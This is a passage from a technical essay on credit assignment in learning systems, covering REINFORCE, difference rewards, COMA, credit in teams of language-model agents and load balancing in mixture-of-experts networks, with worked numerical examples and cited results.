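| 10 | 10% | 3 | 36 |
| 100 | 1% | 10 | 396 |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 32 | 3,996 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0001% | 1,000 | about 4 million |

The number of trials needed grows only in proportion to the number of units, because all the units learn from the same trials.

Williams concluded from simulations that a baseline can make learning much faster, and the example shows why. With 100 units and no baseline, the standard deviation of a unit's adjustment is about 25, a hundred times its average, so the unit would need around 40,000 trials, compared with about 400 with a baseline. The baseline removes the part of the reward that doesn't depend on any unit's actions, but it can't remove the part due to the other units' actions, because the unit has no information about them.

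A statistician who could see every unit's action would still face some of the delay. If each unit's effect could be of any size, she would have 100 unknowns and get one equation from each trial, so she would need at least 100 trials. That is about a quarter of what the units need when each sees only its own action. Varying one unit at a time would not avoid the problem, because each unit would need its own trials.

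### A town that votes for its mayor

Chung (2022), in *Structural Credit Assignment with Coordinated Exploration*, illustrates the difficulty with a town of 99 people who elect either John or Peter as mayor every year. The winner affects the economy, but at first nobody knows which candidate is better, so everyone votes by flipping a coin. Suppose one resident votes for John, Peter wins, and the economy does badly. REINFORCE makes this resident more likely to vote for Peter next time, because voting for John preceded a bad year.

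The lesson is absurd, but such lessons cancel out over the years. A vote changes the result only when the other 98 people split evenly, which happens about 8 per cent of the time (Chung gives 0.0789, but the exact binomial probability is 0.0804). The resident learns the right lesson in those years and learns from noise in all the others. By the standard used in the table, a resident would need about 600 elections to find out which candidate is better. The chance of casting the deciding vote is inversely proportional to the square root of the town's population, so the number of elections needed again grows in proportion to the population.

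Once each resident votes for the better candidate 60 per cent of the time, the town elects that candidate in about 98 per cent of years. A single vote then decides only about 1 per cent of elections, so residents can learn little more from the results.

Chung suggests two ways for the residents to learn faster. Afterwards, they could all act as if they had voted for the winner, which is the idea behind his earlier algorithm, MAP propagation. Or they could tell each other how they intend to vote and then follow the majority. Either way, everyone draws the same conclusion from a bad year under Peter, and one bad year can be enough to turn the town against him.

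Unanimity does the town no harm because it has only one question to settle. The hidden units of a network have to learn different things, so they can't all follow the majority.

### Coordinated exploration

Chung tested the second idea on a larger multiplexer, with 4 address bits and 16 data bits. The network received one of 1,048,576 possible inputs, output 0 or 1, and got a reward of +1 or −1. Chung connected the units in its single hidden layer to one another. Before each output, the program resampled every hidden unit's state 25 times, each time based on the latest states of the others. The program trained the connections between hidden units with the same broadcast reward as the rest of the network.

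Chung varied how strongly the hidden units influenced each other. With 64 hidden units, learning got faster as this strength rose from 0, where the units act independently, to 0.25. Above 0.25, learning got worse because the hidden units responded more to each other than to the input. At 0.75 and higher, the final performance was unstable.

Chung then compared networks with 8, 16, 32, 64, 96 and 128 hidden units. Over the first million trials, the coordinated network learned fastest of all the methods, and at every size it was faster than an approximate form of backpropagation for units that can only be on or off. Over the last million of 4 million trials, it performed about as well as most of the others. A second design needed only two rounds of redrawing and adjusted the hidden connections differently. It learned only moderately faster than independent units, and adding hidden units did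 little to speed it up, but it had the best final performance at every size.

These results show that coordination can help, though the comparison somewhat favours it. Chung tuned the strength of the connections separately for each network size and left settings such as the learning rate untuned. Sampling the hidden units' states takes 25 times as much computation because of the 25 rounds of redrawing, so learning in fewer trials does not mean learning with less computation. He averaged only five runs for each result. The largest network had one layer of 128 hidden units, so the experiments cannot show how the method would work in a large modern network. Chung expected networks with several layers to need further work, because his method coordinates units only within a layer.

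His earlier paper, *Learning by Competition of Self-Interested Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2020), concluded that the noise makes a single broadcast reward impractical for training deep networks. It proposed Weight Maximization, a method that gives each hidden unit its own reward.

### Signals that reach many neurons

The rule appeals to neuroscientists because a neuron needs only its own activity and a signal that could reach many cells at once. Dopamine is the best-known candidate for that signal. In experiments from the 1990s, which Starkweather and Uchida review, the activity of dopamine neurons in the midbrain closely matched a reward prediction error, the difference between the reward an animal gets and the reward it expected. This error is very similar to the reward minus a baseline in Williams's rule. If the brain does learn this way, the signal already leaves out the predictable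 part of the reward, but the noise from the activity of the brain's billions of other neurons would remain.

Some researchers have tried to do without an outside signal. In *A Foundational Theory for Decentralized Sensory Learning*, Mårtensson, Enander and colleagues (2025) object that popular models in neuroscience and artificial intelligence rely on error measurements from outside the network. They interpret the brain as a negative feedback control system, which acts to reduce a signal as a thermostat does, and derive learning rules local to each cell. Klopf rejected a similar view when he argued that animals seek a maximum and not a steady state. Without a common reward, other cells' exploration would no longer swamp the signal each cell learns from. But the theory then needs an explanation of why cells that each regulate their own inputs would end up serving the animal, which was also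 the difficulty with Klopf's hedonistic neurons.

As a compromise, Chung suggests that a network might send a different reward to each layer, whose units would coordinate among themselves, much as dopamine neurons do not all seem to carry the same signal. In the example of 100 units, dividing them into ten groups of ten with a separate reward for each group would raise a unit's share of the variance from 1 to 10 per cent and cut the trials it needs from 396 to 36. But this requires knowing what each group contributed, so the credit assignment problem remains, now among groups instead of units.

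## A separate reward for each unit's contribution

A reward can be different for each member of a team and still rise exactly when the team does better. Groves designed pay of this kind for a conglomerate, whose divisions affect one another only through head office, for example when it hands out a scarce resource. Head office relies on what the managers report, so a manager who simply keeps his own division's profit may gain by misreporting. Groves instead gives manager i

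vᵢ + E[profits of the other divisions | reports] − Aᵢ,

where vᵢ is his own division's profit, the middle term is what head office expects the other divisions to earn, given the reports, and Aᵢ is a fixed charge.

Suppose head office has one machine to allocate. The first division would earn 6 with it, the second would earn 9, and neither earns anything without it. If the first manager kept only his own profit, he would claim the machine was worth 10 and get it. Under Groves's scheme, he receives 9 before the charge if he reports honestly and 6 if he exaggerates, so lying costs him 3, the same amount it costs the organisation. If the second manager gets the machine and wastes it, the first loses nothing, whereas under profit-sharing his pay would fall too.

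### Subtracting what the others did

No report or decision affects the charge Aᵢ, so it can be any size without changing a manager's incentives. The charge could even vary, as long as it depended only on what other people did. Difference rewards use this freedom to remove noise. Write G(zᵢ, z₋ᵢ) for the team's result when unit i takes action zᵢ and the others take the actions z₋ᵢ, and let cᵢ be a default action such as doing nothing. The difference reward is

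Dᵢ = G(zᵢ, z₋ᵢ) − G(cᵢ, z₋ᵢ).

If unit i switches from action a to action b while the others keep their actions, the subtracted term stays the same because zᵢ does not appear in it. Dᵢ therefore changes by G(b, z₋ᵢ) − G(a, z₋ᵢ), which equals the change in the team's result. Tumer and Wolpert, in *Collectives for the Optimal Combination of Imperfect Objects*, call a reward with this kind of alignment "factored". Their Wonderful Life Utility is a difference reward with a fixed default action.

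In the example of 100 units whose reward is the number that fire, a unit whose default is silence gets a difference reward of 1 if it fires and 0 if it doesn't, because the other 99 units cancel out. With a broadcast reward and a baseline, it took about 400 trials to detect that firing was right for a unit. With the difference reward, every trial in which the unit fires makes it more likely to fire again, and the other trials leave it unchanged.

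The noise doesn't cancel completely if a unit's effect depends on what the others do. A lifter's effect, for example, depends on whether the partner works hard, which might happen half of the time.

| Reward to the lifter | He works: partner works / coasts | He coasts: partner works / coasts | Signal-to-noise ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole value of the load | 120 / 80 | 80 / 60 | 1.9 |
| Difference from coasting | 40 / 20 | 0 / 0 | 4.2 |
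| Difference from his average | 20 / 10 | −20 / −10 | 6.0 |

In every row, working raises his reward by 30 on average. The ratio is this 30 divided by the typical variation his partner causes. In the last row, the subtracted amount is the average of the load's value if he worked and its value if he coasted, given what his partner did. Tumer and Wolpert found that, under some approximations, subtracting an average over a unit's own actions gives the highest ratio of any difference reward. They call this version the Aristocrat Utility.

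Like credit by removal, difference rewards need not add up to the output. If both lifters work hard, each gets 40, although their hard work adds only 60 in total. Difference rewards also do not remove bad equilibria. It is still an equilibrium for both lifters to coast, as it was when each received the whole value of the load.

Tumer and Wolpert tested the idea on a set of measuring devices with fixed errors. The task was to choose a subset with an average error as close to zero as possible, and one simple learner per device decided whether to include it. With 100 devices, learners that all received the team's result did worse than a basic search that tried random choices and kept the best. Learners rewarded by the difference from their average did best, and with 1,000 devices they outperformed the search by a factor of twenty. Learners rewarded by the difference from a fixed default could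 not exploit the extra devices in the same way. Each run lasted only 200 steps, too few for more sophisticated searches.

### The cost of a counterfactual

A difference reward subtracts a result that never happened. For the measuring devices, a formula gives that result. In Chung's town of 99 voters, a resident's reward would depend on how the economy would have done under the other mayor, and anyone who knew that could tell the town whom to elect.

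If a program can rerun the task, measuring each unit's contribution takes a separate run in which that unit acts differently. In one experiment, *Look Back* (2026) uses K + 1 runs for a group of K agents, the actual run and one altered run per agent. It then trains a model on the data to predict the counterfactuals.

Foerster, Farquhar and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Multi-Agent Policy Gradients*, faced a task that they could not easily rerun, battles in the video game StarCraft in which a separate agent controls each fighter. Their method, COMA, trains a network called a critic to estimate Q(s, u), the expected future reward when the state of the battle is s and the agents take the actions u. Agent a learns from

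Q(s, u) − Σ πᵃ(u′) Q(s, (u⁻ᵃ, u′)),

where u⁻ᵃ stands for the other agents' actions and πᵃ(u′) is the probability that agent a takes action u′. The sum is the average over everything the agent might have done, so this is the last row of the lifters' table with estimated values. An error in the subtracted average does not bias learning, because that average doesn't depend on the action the agent took. An error in the first term can.

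The critic takes the other agents' actions as inputs and outputs one value for each action available to agent a. With five agents and ten actions each, it needs 10 outputs instead of 100,000. It has information about the whole battlefield, but only during training. Each agent can observe only what is within its firing range.

| Average share of battles won | Separate critics (better of two versions) | Central critic, same baseline for all agents | COMA | Hand-written rule |
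|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 marines | 56% | 83% | 87% | 35% |
| 5 marines | 63% | 71% | 81% | 66% |
| 5 wraiths | 57% | 76% | 82% | 70% |
| 2 dragoons, 3 zealots | 27% | 39% | 47% | 63% |

The second and third columns differ only in the baseline, so the gap of 4 to 10 percentage points between them comes from giving each agent a separate baseline. In three of the four scenarios, replacing separate critics with a central one made a larger difference. In the last one, all the methods did worse than a hand-written rule that told the agents to run into range and attack one enemy at a time.

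### Credit in teams of language models

Baselines like COMA's remain widely used, according to *Addressing Exogenous Variability in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026). Recent methods differ mainly in what replaces the agent and how they limit the computation for the extra runs. *World Models as Adversaries* (2026) trains attackers to make a motion planner fail, and switches them to a background role instead of deleting them from the scene. *COLLATOR* (2026) runs its counterfactuals only during training and reuses the output of any worker whose instructions have not changed. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026) describes two methods that avoid reruns. In one, a language model reads the whole conversation and judges each agent's contribution. In the other, it writes a program that computes the credit.

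In *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-Agent Collaboration*, Li, Tian and colleagues (2026) trained pairs of language models on mathematics problems. A Thinker writes out some reasoning, and a Solver reads it and gives the answer. The Thinker's credit is the pair's score minus the Solver's score when it works alone. The Solver has to answer again without the Thinker's text, because reusing its original answer would always give the Thinker zero credit. The method has no matching counterfactual for the Solver, because without the Solver there is no answer to score.

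On a test of 500 problems, all four models scored higher with this credit than with a shared reward, but only by 1 to 2.2 points. Results on other tests were mixed, and on one small test a model's accuracy fell from 57.5 to 45 per cent. With a different training algorithm, another model scored 84.4 per cent on the 500 problems with this credit and 87 per cent with the shared reward. The method also calls the answer checker more often than the shared reward does, and Li and colleagues did not give the shared reward the same amount of computation.

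A single counterfactual run can add noise, which may explain part of this. Suppose the Thinker's text makes no difference, and the pair and the lone Solver each succeed on 30 per cent of attempts, independently. The variance of the Thinker's adjustments is then proportional to the average squared reward. That is 0.30 for the shared reward and 0.42 for the difference, because the difference includes the randomness of two runs. Subtracting a constant 0.3 from the shared reward would give 0.21, and averaging many solo runs would come close to that but take more compute. Li and colleagues proved that their credit is guaranteed to reduce variance only if the counterfactual score is a better baseline than zero.

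Developers do not always need to credit each agent separately. In *Avalon-M1*, Zarov, Course and colleagues (2026) trained organisations of up to nine agents, made up of a chief executive and the specialists it hires. Within each attempt at a task, every word that any agent wrote received the same training signal, which compared the attempt's total reward with those of other attempts at the same task. Over 200 training steps, the average score on 16 benchmarks rose from 46.3 to 51.8 per cent. All the agents were copies of one model, so training had only a single set of weights to improve. Zarov and colleagues did not test separate credit for each agent, which might have done better.

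### Credit from the next layer

Inside a network, the units that receive a unit's output can provide some of the missing information without a rerun. Kenny Young (2022), in *Hindsight Network Credit Assignment*, applied this to units with discrete outputs, such as firing or staying silent. Let p be the probability that a unit fires, q₁ the probability that the units it feeds would have done what they did if it had fired, and q₀ the same probability if it had stayed silent. Each weight changes by

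Δwⱼ = α · r · p(1 − p) · (q₁ − q₀)/(pq₁ + (1 − p)q₀) · xⱼ.

Suppose p is 0.5, the input is 1, and the unit feeds a single other unit, which fires with probability 0.8 if the first unit fires and 0.2 if it doesn't. Suppose also that the second unit fires. REINFORCE changes the first unit's weight by 0.5αr if the first unit fired and by −0.5αr if it didn't. Given that the second unit fired, there is an 80 per cent chance that the first one did, so the average change is 0.3αr. Young's rule changes the weight by 0.3αr whether or not the first unit fired. If the first unit has no effect on the second, q₁ equals q₀ and the weight doesn't change.

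Young proved that this gives the same average change as REINFORCE and never a higher variance. For units that can only fire or stay silent, it takes about as much computation as backpropagation. But all units still share the reward r, so noise from the rest of the network remains. When networks were rewarded for each handwritten digit they classified correctly, Young's method did much better than REINFORCE with one, two or three hidden layers, but both methods did worse as he added layers.

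### Weight Maximization

Chung's Weight Maximization, from *Learning by Competition of Self-Interested Reinforcement Learning Agents*, also uses the next layer to assign credit, but gives each hidden unit its own reward. The reward is the growth in the unit's outgoing weights, the strengths of its connections to the units it feeds. Those weights will grow large if the unit's output is useful and shrink towards zero if it is random noise.

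After each attempt, the output unit adjusts its weights with the REINFORCE rule and the ordinary reward. Each hidden unit that feeds it then receives

v · Δv,

which is the sum, over its outgoing connections, of each weight times the change in that weight. If a weight rises from 2 to 2.1, the reward is 0.2. If it goes from −2 to −2.1, the reward is also 0.2, because the connection has become stronger in the other direction. The hidden unit puts this reward into the same REINFORCE rule and adjusts its incoming weights. These are the outgoing weights of the layer below, so the process continues down to the first layer. The cost is about the same as backpropagation.

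The exact change in the squared length of the outgoing weights is 2v · Δv + |Δv|². Chung drops the last term, which is negligible when the learning rate is small, and the factor of 2 doesn't affect the direction of learning.

His proof that this roughly serves the team connects it to the difference reward. Let h be the unit's output and g(hv) the team's expected reward when the unit sends the signal hv. On average, the unit's reward is proportional to hv · ∇g(hv), the signal times the slope of g. This is a linear estimate of g(hv) − g(0), the difference reward with silence as the default. It can be computed without a rerun, but it relies on the slope at the unit's current weights to estimate the unit's whole effect, and the error grows with the squared length of those weights.

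For example, suppose one hidden unit feeds an output unit that fires with probability 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ), where s is the outgoing weight if the hidden unit fires and 0 if it doesn't. The team's reward is 1 when the output unit fires.

| Outgoing weight | What firing adds to the team's reward | Straight-line estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| 1 | 0.23 | 0.20 |
| 2 | 0.38 | 0.21 |
| 4 | 0.48 | 0.07 |

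The hidden unit is most useful with a weight of 4, yet its reward for firing is smaller than with a weight of 0.5, because the output unit is already nearly certain to fire and its weights hardly change. Chung noted that the more successful a unit is, the more misaligned it is with the team. The errors also build up from layer to layer. The match is exact only in special cases, such as when the network and the reward are both piecewise linear.

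Chung's remedy is weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step and so keeps the network where the estimate is fairly accurate. It also limits how much weight the units in one layer can give to those below, so the lower units compete for it. Chung describes the method as turning a cooperative game into a competitive one, but he calls a game competitive whenever the players receive different rewards. Difference rewards would also make a game competitive in this sense, although they never reward a unit for harming the team.

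He tested the method on the same large multiplexer that he later used for coordinated exploration, and on three standard control tasks: balancing a pole on a cart, swinging up a jointed arm and landing a spacecraft. The network had hidden layers of 64 and 32 units. Higher scores are better, and because they are averages over all attempts in training, faster learning raises them.

| Method | Multiplexer | Pole | Arm | Spacecraft |
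|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight Maximization | 0.81 | 390 | −97 | 111 |
| REINFORCE | 0.29 | 164 | −134 | −94 |
| REINFORCE with an added noise-reduction method | 0.28 | 364 | −112 | −66 |
| Approximate backpropagation, on/off units | 0.76 | 421 | −99 | 48 |
| Backpropagation, continuous units | 0.84 | 412 | −92 | 72 |

A right answer on the multiplexer earns 1 and a wrong one −1, so a score of 0.81 means that about 90 per cent of answers were right over the whole of training, compared with about 65 per cent for REINFORCE.

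Chung then varied the network's size on the multiplexer. REINFORCE did best at a quarter of the base size, with layers of 16 and 8 units. Weight Maximization and backpropagation both improved as the network grew. Some weight decay helped, and a strength of 0.01 worked best, which fits the theorem. Other measures of weight size made little difference.

The hidden units also learned less redundant signals. After training on the pole task, the average absolute correlation between units in the first hidden layer was 0.69, compared with 0.89 under approximate backpropagation. Chung thought competition might explain this, because a unit that duplicates another is less useful.

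He also tried a version meant to be closer to biology, in which a unit's actions affect its rewards over a longer period, as they would if synapses changed gradually. It did worse on all three control tasks, scoring only 39 on the spacecraft task. Chung also found the basic method inefficient for continuous-valued units, and suggested that each unit would need its own baseline to learn as fast as backpropagation.

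## Unused experts in mixture-of-experts networks

Weight Maximization makes the units of a network compete for the weight that the next layer gives them. In a mixture-of-experts network, a common design for large language models, components called experts compete for inputs instead, and one that gets none stops learning. Unless developers act to prevent it, a few experts tend to receive nearly all the inputs, much as a few members of a team might do all the work. This is known as expert collapse.

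### How a token reaches an expert

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, in a series of layers. A mixture-of-experts layer contains several small networks, the experts, side by side. In the version that Fedus, Zoph and Shazeer (2021), in *Switch Transformers*, describe, each token goes through these steps:

1. A router, which is a small set of trainable weights, gives expert i a score hᵢ for the token. It then converts the scores into probabilities that add up to 1, using pᵢ = exp(hᵢ) / (exp(h₁) + … + exp(h_N)), where N is the number of experts.
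2. The k experts with the highest probabilities process the token, and the others do nothing.
3. The layer multiplies the output of each selected expert by its probability and adds up the results.
4. During training, backpropagation adjusts the router and the selected experts.

Suppose four experts have probabilities of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, and k is 2. The output is 0.4 times the first expert's output plus 0.3 times the second's. A small change to the third expert's weights would not affect the result, so backpropagation gives them a gradient of zero.

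The mixture-of-experts design lets a model have many more parameters than it uses at any one time. The Chinese AI company DeepSeek (2024) reported that its model DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion for each token.

### How a small lead grows

In *Outrageously Large Neural Networks*, Shazeer, Mirhoseini and colleagues (2017) built layers with up to thousands of experts and found that the router tended to settle on the same few for every input. The imbalance reinforces itself because the favoured experts train faster and the router then selects them even more.

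For example, suppose the first of two experts starts with an average error of 4.9 on code and 5.0 on mathematics, and the second starts with the reverse. Ideally, each would take the subject it is slightly better at. But suppose the router learns to sort code before mathematics. The first expert gets the code, and its error there falls to 3.0. Code and mathematics have something in common, so its error on mathematics also falls, to 4.5. The second expert has had no training, so its error on mathematics is still 4.9. The router now gets a lower error by sending mathematics to the first expert too, and the second expert receives no data.

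If the first expert has to use the same weights for both subjects, its error might settle at 3.5 on each, whereas two specialists might have reached 3.0. But moving a single mathematics token to the second expert would increase that token's error, so the network is stuck at a local optimum, much as Williams's units could settle permanently on the worse of two actions.

Hou and Yurtsever (2026), in *Rethinking MoE Load Balancing as Feedback Control*, measured how unevenly tokens are distributed among experts. They trained small language models with 16, 32 or 64 experts per layer, an eighth of which processed each token, and switched the training text to computer code halfway through. Without any balancing, 5 to 24 per cent of the experts ended up with less than a hundredth of an equal share of the tokens, and 38 to 56 per cent with less than a quarter. The busiest expert in a layer processed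 68 to 92 per cent of all tokens on average, compared with 12.5 per cent under equal use. These figures come from one run per setting.

### Penalties for uneven use

Shazeer and colleagues added a penalty to the training error. They defined an expert's importance as the sum of its probabilities over a batch, which is the set of texts that the network processes before each update of its weights. The penalty is

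w · (standard deviation of importance / mean importance)²,

where w is a constant that they set by hand. Because an expert could be important by having large probabilities on only a few tokens, they added a second penalty for uneven numbers of tokens.

Fedus and colleagues sent each token to only one expert and combined the two penalties into one:

α · N · (f₁P₁ + f₂P₂ + … + f_N P_N),

where fᵢ is the share of tokens that expert i receives, Pᵢ is its average probability over the batch, and α is a small constant. With four experts whose shares of both tokens and probability are 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, the penalty before multiplying by α is

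4 × (0.49 + 0.01 + 0.01 + 0.01) = 2.08.

With equal shares of 0.25, the balancing term is 1, its minimum when the two sets of shares are the same. Fedus and colleagues multiply the term by α = 0.01, so the uneven layer adds 0.0208 to the training error and the even one adds 0.01.

Training can lower the penalty only through the probabilities, because the token shares change in jumps. Moving 0.1 of the average probability from the first expert to another lowers the penalty by 4 × 0.1 × (0.7 − 0.1) = 0.24 before scaling. The token shares are then supposed to shift in the same direction as the probabilities.

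Equal average probabilities don't always produce equal token shares. If the average probabilities of four experts are all 0.25 but their token shares are 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, the penalty is 4 × 0.25 × 1 = 1, as low as under perfect balance. Microsoft Research's *Sigma-MoE-Tiny Technical Report* (2025) describes a model that has 96 experts per layer and uses one for each token. In its lowest layer, the probabilities became nearly equal, while the busiest expert received almost three times an equal share of the tokens and the least busy received almost none. The penalty improved without balancing the experts' use, just as paying workers for a measurable part of their job can improve the measure without the result it stands for.

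Microsoft Research fixed this by using between two and eight experts per token in the lowest eight layers for the first 90 per cent of training, then switched to one. After further training, the model scored 63.5 per cent on a test of general knowledge, slightly below the 63.7 per cent for a version that kept the extra experts.

### Limits on how much one expert can take

Fedus and colleagues also capped the number of tokens that an expert can process in a batch:

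capacity = (tokens in the batch / number of experts) × capacity factor.

If four experts share 800 tokens and the capacity factor is 1.25, each can process 250. When the router sends 560 tokens to one expert, 310 of them exceed its capacity. The layer drops these tokens, meaning they pass to the next layer unchanged. With a higher capacity factor, the layer drops fewer tokens but wastes memory and computation on unused capacity.

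Fedus and colleagues typically dropped under 1 per cent of tokens when they used the penalty. With a capacity factor of 1.25, their model performed about as well as with 2 and ran slightly faster. A cap limits the load on the hardware, but it does little to bring an idle expert into use, because the dropped tokens aren't sent to another expert.

Another method lets each expert choose an equal number of tokens, which guarantees balance. Wang, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Auxiliary-Loss-Free Load Balancing Strategy for Mixture-of-Experts*, object that whether an expert chooses a token then depends on later tokens in the text, which a model learning to predict the next token can exploit. They calculated that nine layers of 16 experts each could leak about 50 bits per token, enough to identify the next one.

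### Adjusting the scores without a penalty

Wang and colleagues criticise the penalty because it changes the router's weights for a reason unrelated to predicting text. They instead give each expert a bias bᵢ that starts at zero and affects only the choice of experts. If sᵢ is the router's score for an expert, the layer selects the k experts with the highest values of

sᵢ + bᵢ.

After each batch, the bias of every expert that received more than an equal share of the tokens falls by a small step u, and the bias of every expert that received less rises by u. The layer still weights each expert's output by the original sᵢ, and backpropagation does not update the bias.

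Suppose every batch consists of the same four tokens and each goes to one of two experts:

| Token | Score for A | Score for B | Lead of A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| 2 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| 3 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| 4 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.2 |

At first, expert A gets all four tokens. If u is 0.001, the value Wang and colleagues preferred, the gap between the two experts' biases grows by 0.002 per batch. Token 4 moves to expert B after about 100 batches and token 3 after about 200. Each expert then has two tokens, and the biases stop changing.

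Wang and colleagues tested the method on models with 1 billion and 3 billion parameters. They measured quality by perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing between, so lower is better. In the smaller model, the busiest expert received 4 per cent more than an equal share of tokens with the method, compared with 72 per cent more under the penalty. Perplexity was 9.50 with the method and 9.56 under the penalty. The larger model gave similar results. DeepSeek used the method for DeepSeek-V3 but kept a very small penalty to prevent extreme imbalance within a single text.

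The method can also fail, as it did when Microsoft Research tried it with 96 experts and one expert per token. One expert in the lowest layer received almost half of all tokens, nearly 40 times an equal share, and another received none. Because the imbalance persisted, the biases kept growing until they outweighed the router's scores, and nearly every token went to whichever expert had the highest bias at the time.

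A step of fixed size ignores how far an expert is from an equal share. Hou and Yurtsever instead made the step proportional to the shortfall or excess, measured as a fraction of an equal share. These are their results with 64 experts, over the last 2,000 of 33,000 training steps. The ranges cover three different mixtures of training text:

| Method | Tokens processed by the busiest expert | Experts with under a quarter of an equal share | Perplexity |
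|---|---|---|---|
| No balancing | 89–92% | 45–56% | 3.23–3.30 |
| Penalty | 28–31% | 0.2–1.1% | 3.21–3.29 |
| Bias, fixed steps | 23–28% | 0% | 3.22–3.31 |
| Bias, proportional steps | 18% | 0% | 3.21–3.30 |

Any one of the methods nearly eliminates idle experts under these conditions. Surprisingly, perplexity barely depended on balance, although the single run without balancing left a sixth to a quarter of the experts with almost no tokens. The models were small and the runs short, so imbalance may well harm larger models more. Uneven use can also slow computation, which perplexity doesn't measure, because developers often place experts on different processors and a layer can't finish until the busiest one has.

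### What balance does to specialisation

*The Evolution of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures in Large Language Models*, a 2026 survey, points out that preventing collapse and balancing the load on hardware are different aims. Some subjects appear in text more often than others, so experts that specialise may need unequal loads.

The effect of balancing depends on which tokens it covers. Developers usually split a batch among many processors, and each part may contain only a few texts on one subject. If every part has to be balanced, the router must spread even a page of code evenly over all the experts, so none can specialise in code. Qiu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Demons in the Detail*, instead calculated the token shares over the whole batch. In a model with 15 billion parameters, this lowered perplexity from 5.78 to 5.60 and raised the score on a set of school mathematics problems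 from 48 to 54 per cent. When each part was balanced separately, no expert processed more than 15 per cent of the tokens in any of the three subjects they examined. With balancing over the whole batch, many experts each processed over 20 per cent of the mathematics tokens.

The improvement came from the mixture of subjects, not from averaging over more tokens, which makes the shares less noisy. Qiu and colleagues tested this by calculating the shares from a random sample of the whole batch, the same size as one part. In a smaller model, perplexity was 8.04 with either the sample or the whole batch, and 8.17 with separate parts. The bias method also did much better when it used the whole batch.

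According to *Seeing but Not Thinking* (2026), the Qwen3 models use a penalty over the whole batch to balance load across experts, while DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi-VL use biases. *φ-Balancing for Mixture-of-Experts Training* (2026) aims to balance load over all the training data rather than within each batch, and reports sharper specialisation with slightly uneven loads.

Even these looser forms of balance can push tokens to the wrong expert. *Structure Aware Neural Architecture Search for Mixture of Experts* (2026) used data that should be split 19 to 11 between two experts. A strong balance penalty would have pushed the experts away from that split, so the researchers kept the penalty weak and prevented collapse by changing how they collected data. In the experiments of *Provably Learning Mixtures of Linear Experts* (2026), encouraging equal use of the experts sometimes made training less likely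 to succeed, even when the true groups in the data were the same size.

Hou and Yurtsever found a similar drawback when they continued training a published model, OLMoE, on computer code. The models learned the code equally well with or without balancing. On the kind of text OLMoE was trained on earlier, perplexity rose from 5.46 to 7.23 without balancing and to 7.39 with their own balancing method. Accuracy on a test of general knowledge fell from 55 per cent to 50 per cent without balancing and to 46 per cent with their method. They believe that balancing sent code to experts that had specialised in other subjects and overwrote what those experts had learned, but they did not test this directly.

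*Synergistic Intra- and Cross-Layer Regularization Losses for MoE Expert Specialization* (2026) proves that, under certain assumptions, tokens can be divided equally among strongly specialised experts, so balance and specialisation don't always conflict. It doesn't prove that training will find such a division, and the data will still contain unequal amounts of code and poetry.

### Whether an idle expert is shirking

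Unlike a worker who coasts while others lift, an idle expert gains nothing by being idle, because the parts of a neural network have no private cost of effort. Any cost falls on the developer, who pays for the processor the expert occupies.

An expert's workload is not hidden, because the router's choices are recorded. A program can count each expert's tokens exactly, as the bias method does after every batch. When only one expert processes each token, the record also shows which expert handled it, though the final output still depends on many layers. The router assigns the tokens, so the expert has no choice to make. Holmström's remedies would therefore not help, because a larger share of the reward or a group penalty can't make an expert work harder if it never receives a token.

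An idle expert is like a newcomer who can't get work without experience and so never gains any. The employer may be right to pass over the newcomer on any given day. In the example of code and mathematics, the second expert is worse at mathematics by 0.4 per token. The loss comes later, because the employer never finds out how good the newcomer could have become. Collapse can happen even though the experts and the router all train to reduce the same error and so have no conflict of interest.

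Balancing then resembles a hiring quota. Sending mathematics to the second expert raises the error by 0.4 per token at first, but if both experts eventually reach an error of 3.0, the network's error ends up 0.5 per token lower on each subject. A quota that ignores subjects may help less. If 70 per cent of the tokens are code, equal loads force code tokens making up 20 per cent of all tokens onto the mathematics expert.

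The closest published account in economic terms is probably that of Han and Zhong (2025), in *A Theoretical Framework for Auxiliary-Loss-Free Load Balancing of Sparse Mixture-of-Experts*, who work at the University of Chicago's business school. They treat the bias method as a way of solving an assignment problem, which is to choose experts so that the total score is as high as possible, subject to two conditions:

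- Each token goes to exactly k experts.
- Each expert gets an equal share of the tokens.

In the four-token example, the best equal division sends tokens 3 and 4 to B, for a total score of 2.4. The bias method finds this division because it first moves the tokens with the weakest preference for A. Sending tokens 1 and 2 to B instead would give a total of 1.6.

Han and Zhong show that the biases act as the problem's dual variables, which measure how much a constraint limits the best achievable result. *Network Revenue Management with Demand Learning and Fair Resource-Consumption Balancing* (2022) notes that economists call the best value of such a variable a shadow price. The biases make an overused expert harder to select until the tokens least suited to it go to other experts. *Quality-Constrained Routing over a Fixed Pool of Quantized Mixture-of-Experts Instances* (2026) uses shadow prices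 explicitly for the related problem of dividing users' requests among several compressed copies of a model.

This is an economic theory of allocation rather than of teams, because the experts in Han and Zhong's model have no effort to hide and no pay to share. The developers of the balancing methods likewise attribute collapse to the way training reinforces itself, not to incentives. The price description explains which tokens should move, but it is less helpful on whether any should. Han and Zhong take the scores as fixed or as varying at random from batch to batch, so an expert in their model doesn't improve with use. A quota for newcomers makes sense mainly because newcomers do improve with use.

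## Whether parts of a gradient-trained network can shirk

Expert collapse is not shirking, because an idle expert gains nothing from being idle. Other parts of a neural network can look idle too. Some units help only alongside particular partners, some inputs hardly affect the answer, and developers can remove some layers with little loss of performance. Researchers often describe these effects in terms used for teams, saying that a network lacks an incentive or that a layer free-rides. Whether those terms fit depends on what moral hazard requires.

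### Four conditions

A member of a team can shirk only if all of these hold:

- The member has a payoff of its own, which can rise while the team's result gets worse.
- It has a choice about how much to contribute.
- Whoever rewards it cannot see what it chose.
- Its reward differs from its marginal effect on the team's result.

Two lifters who split the proceeds equally meet all four conditions. Lifting tires them, each decides how hard to lift, the foreman sees only the load, and a lifter whose hard work adds $40 to the proceeds gets $20 of it.

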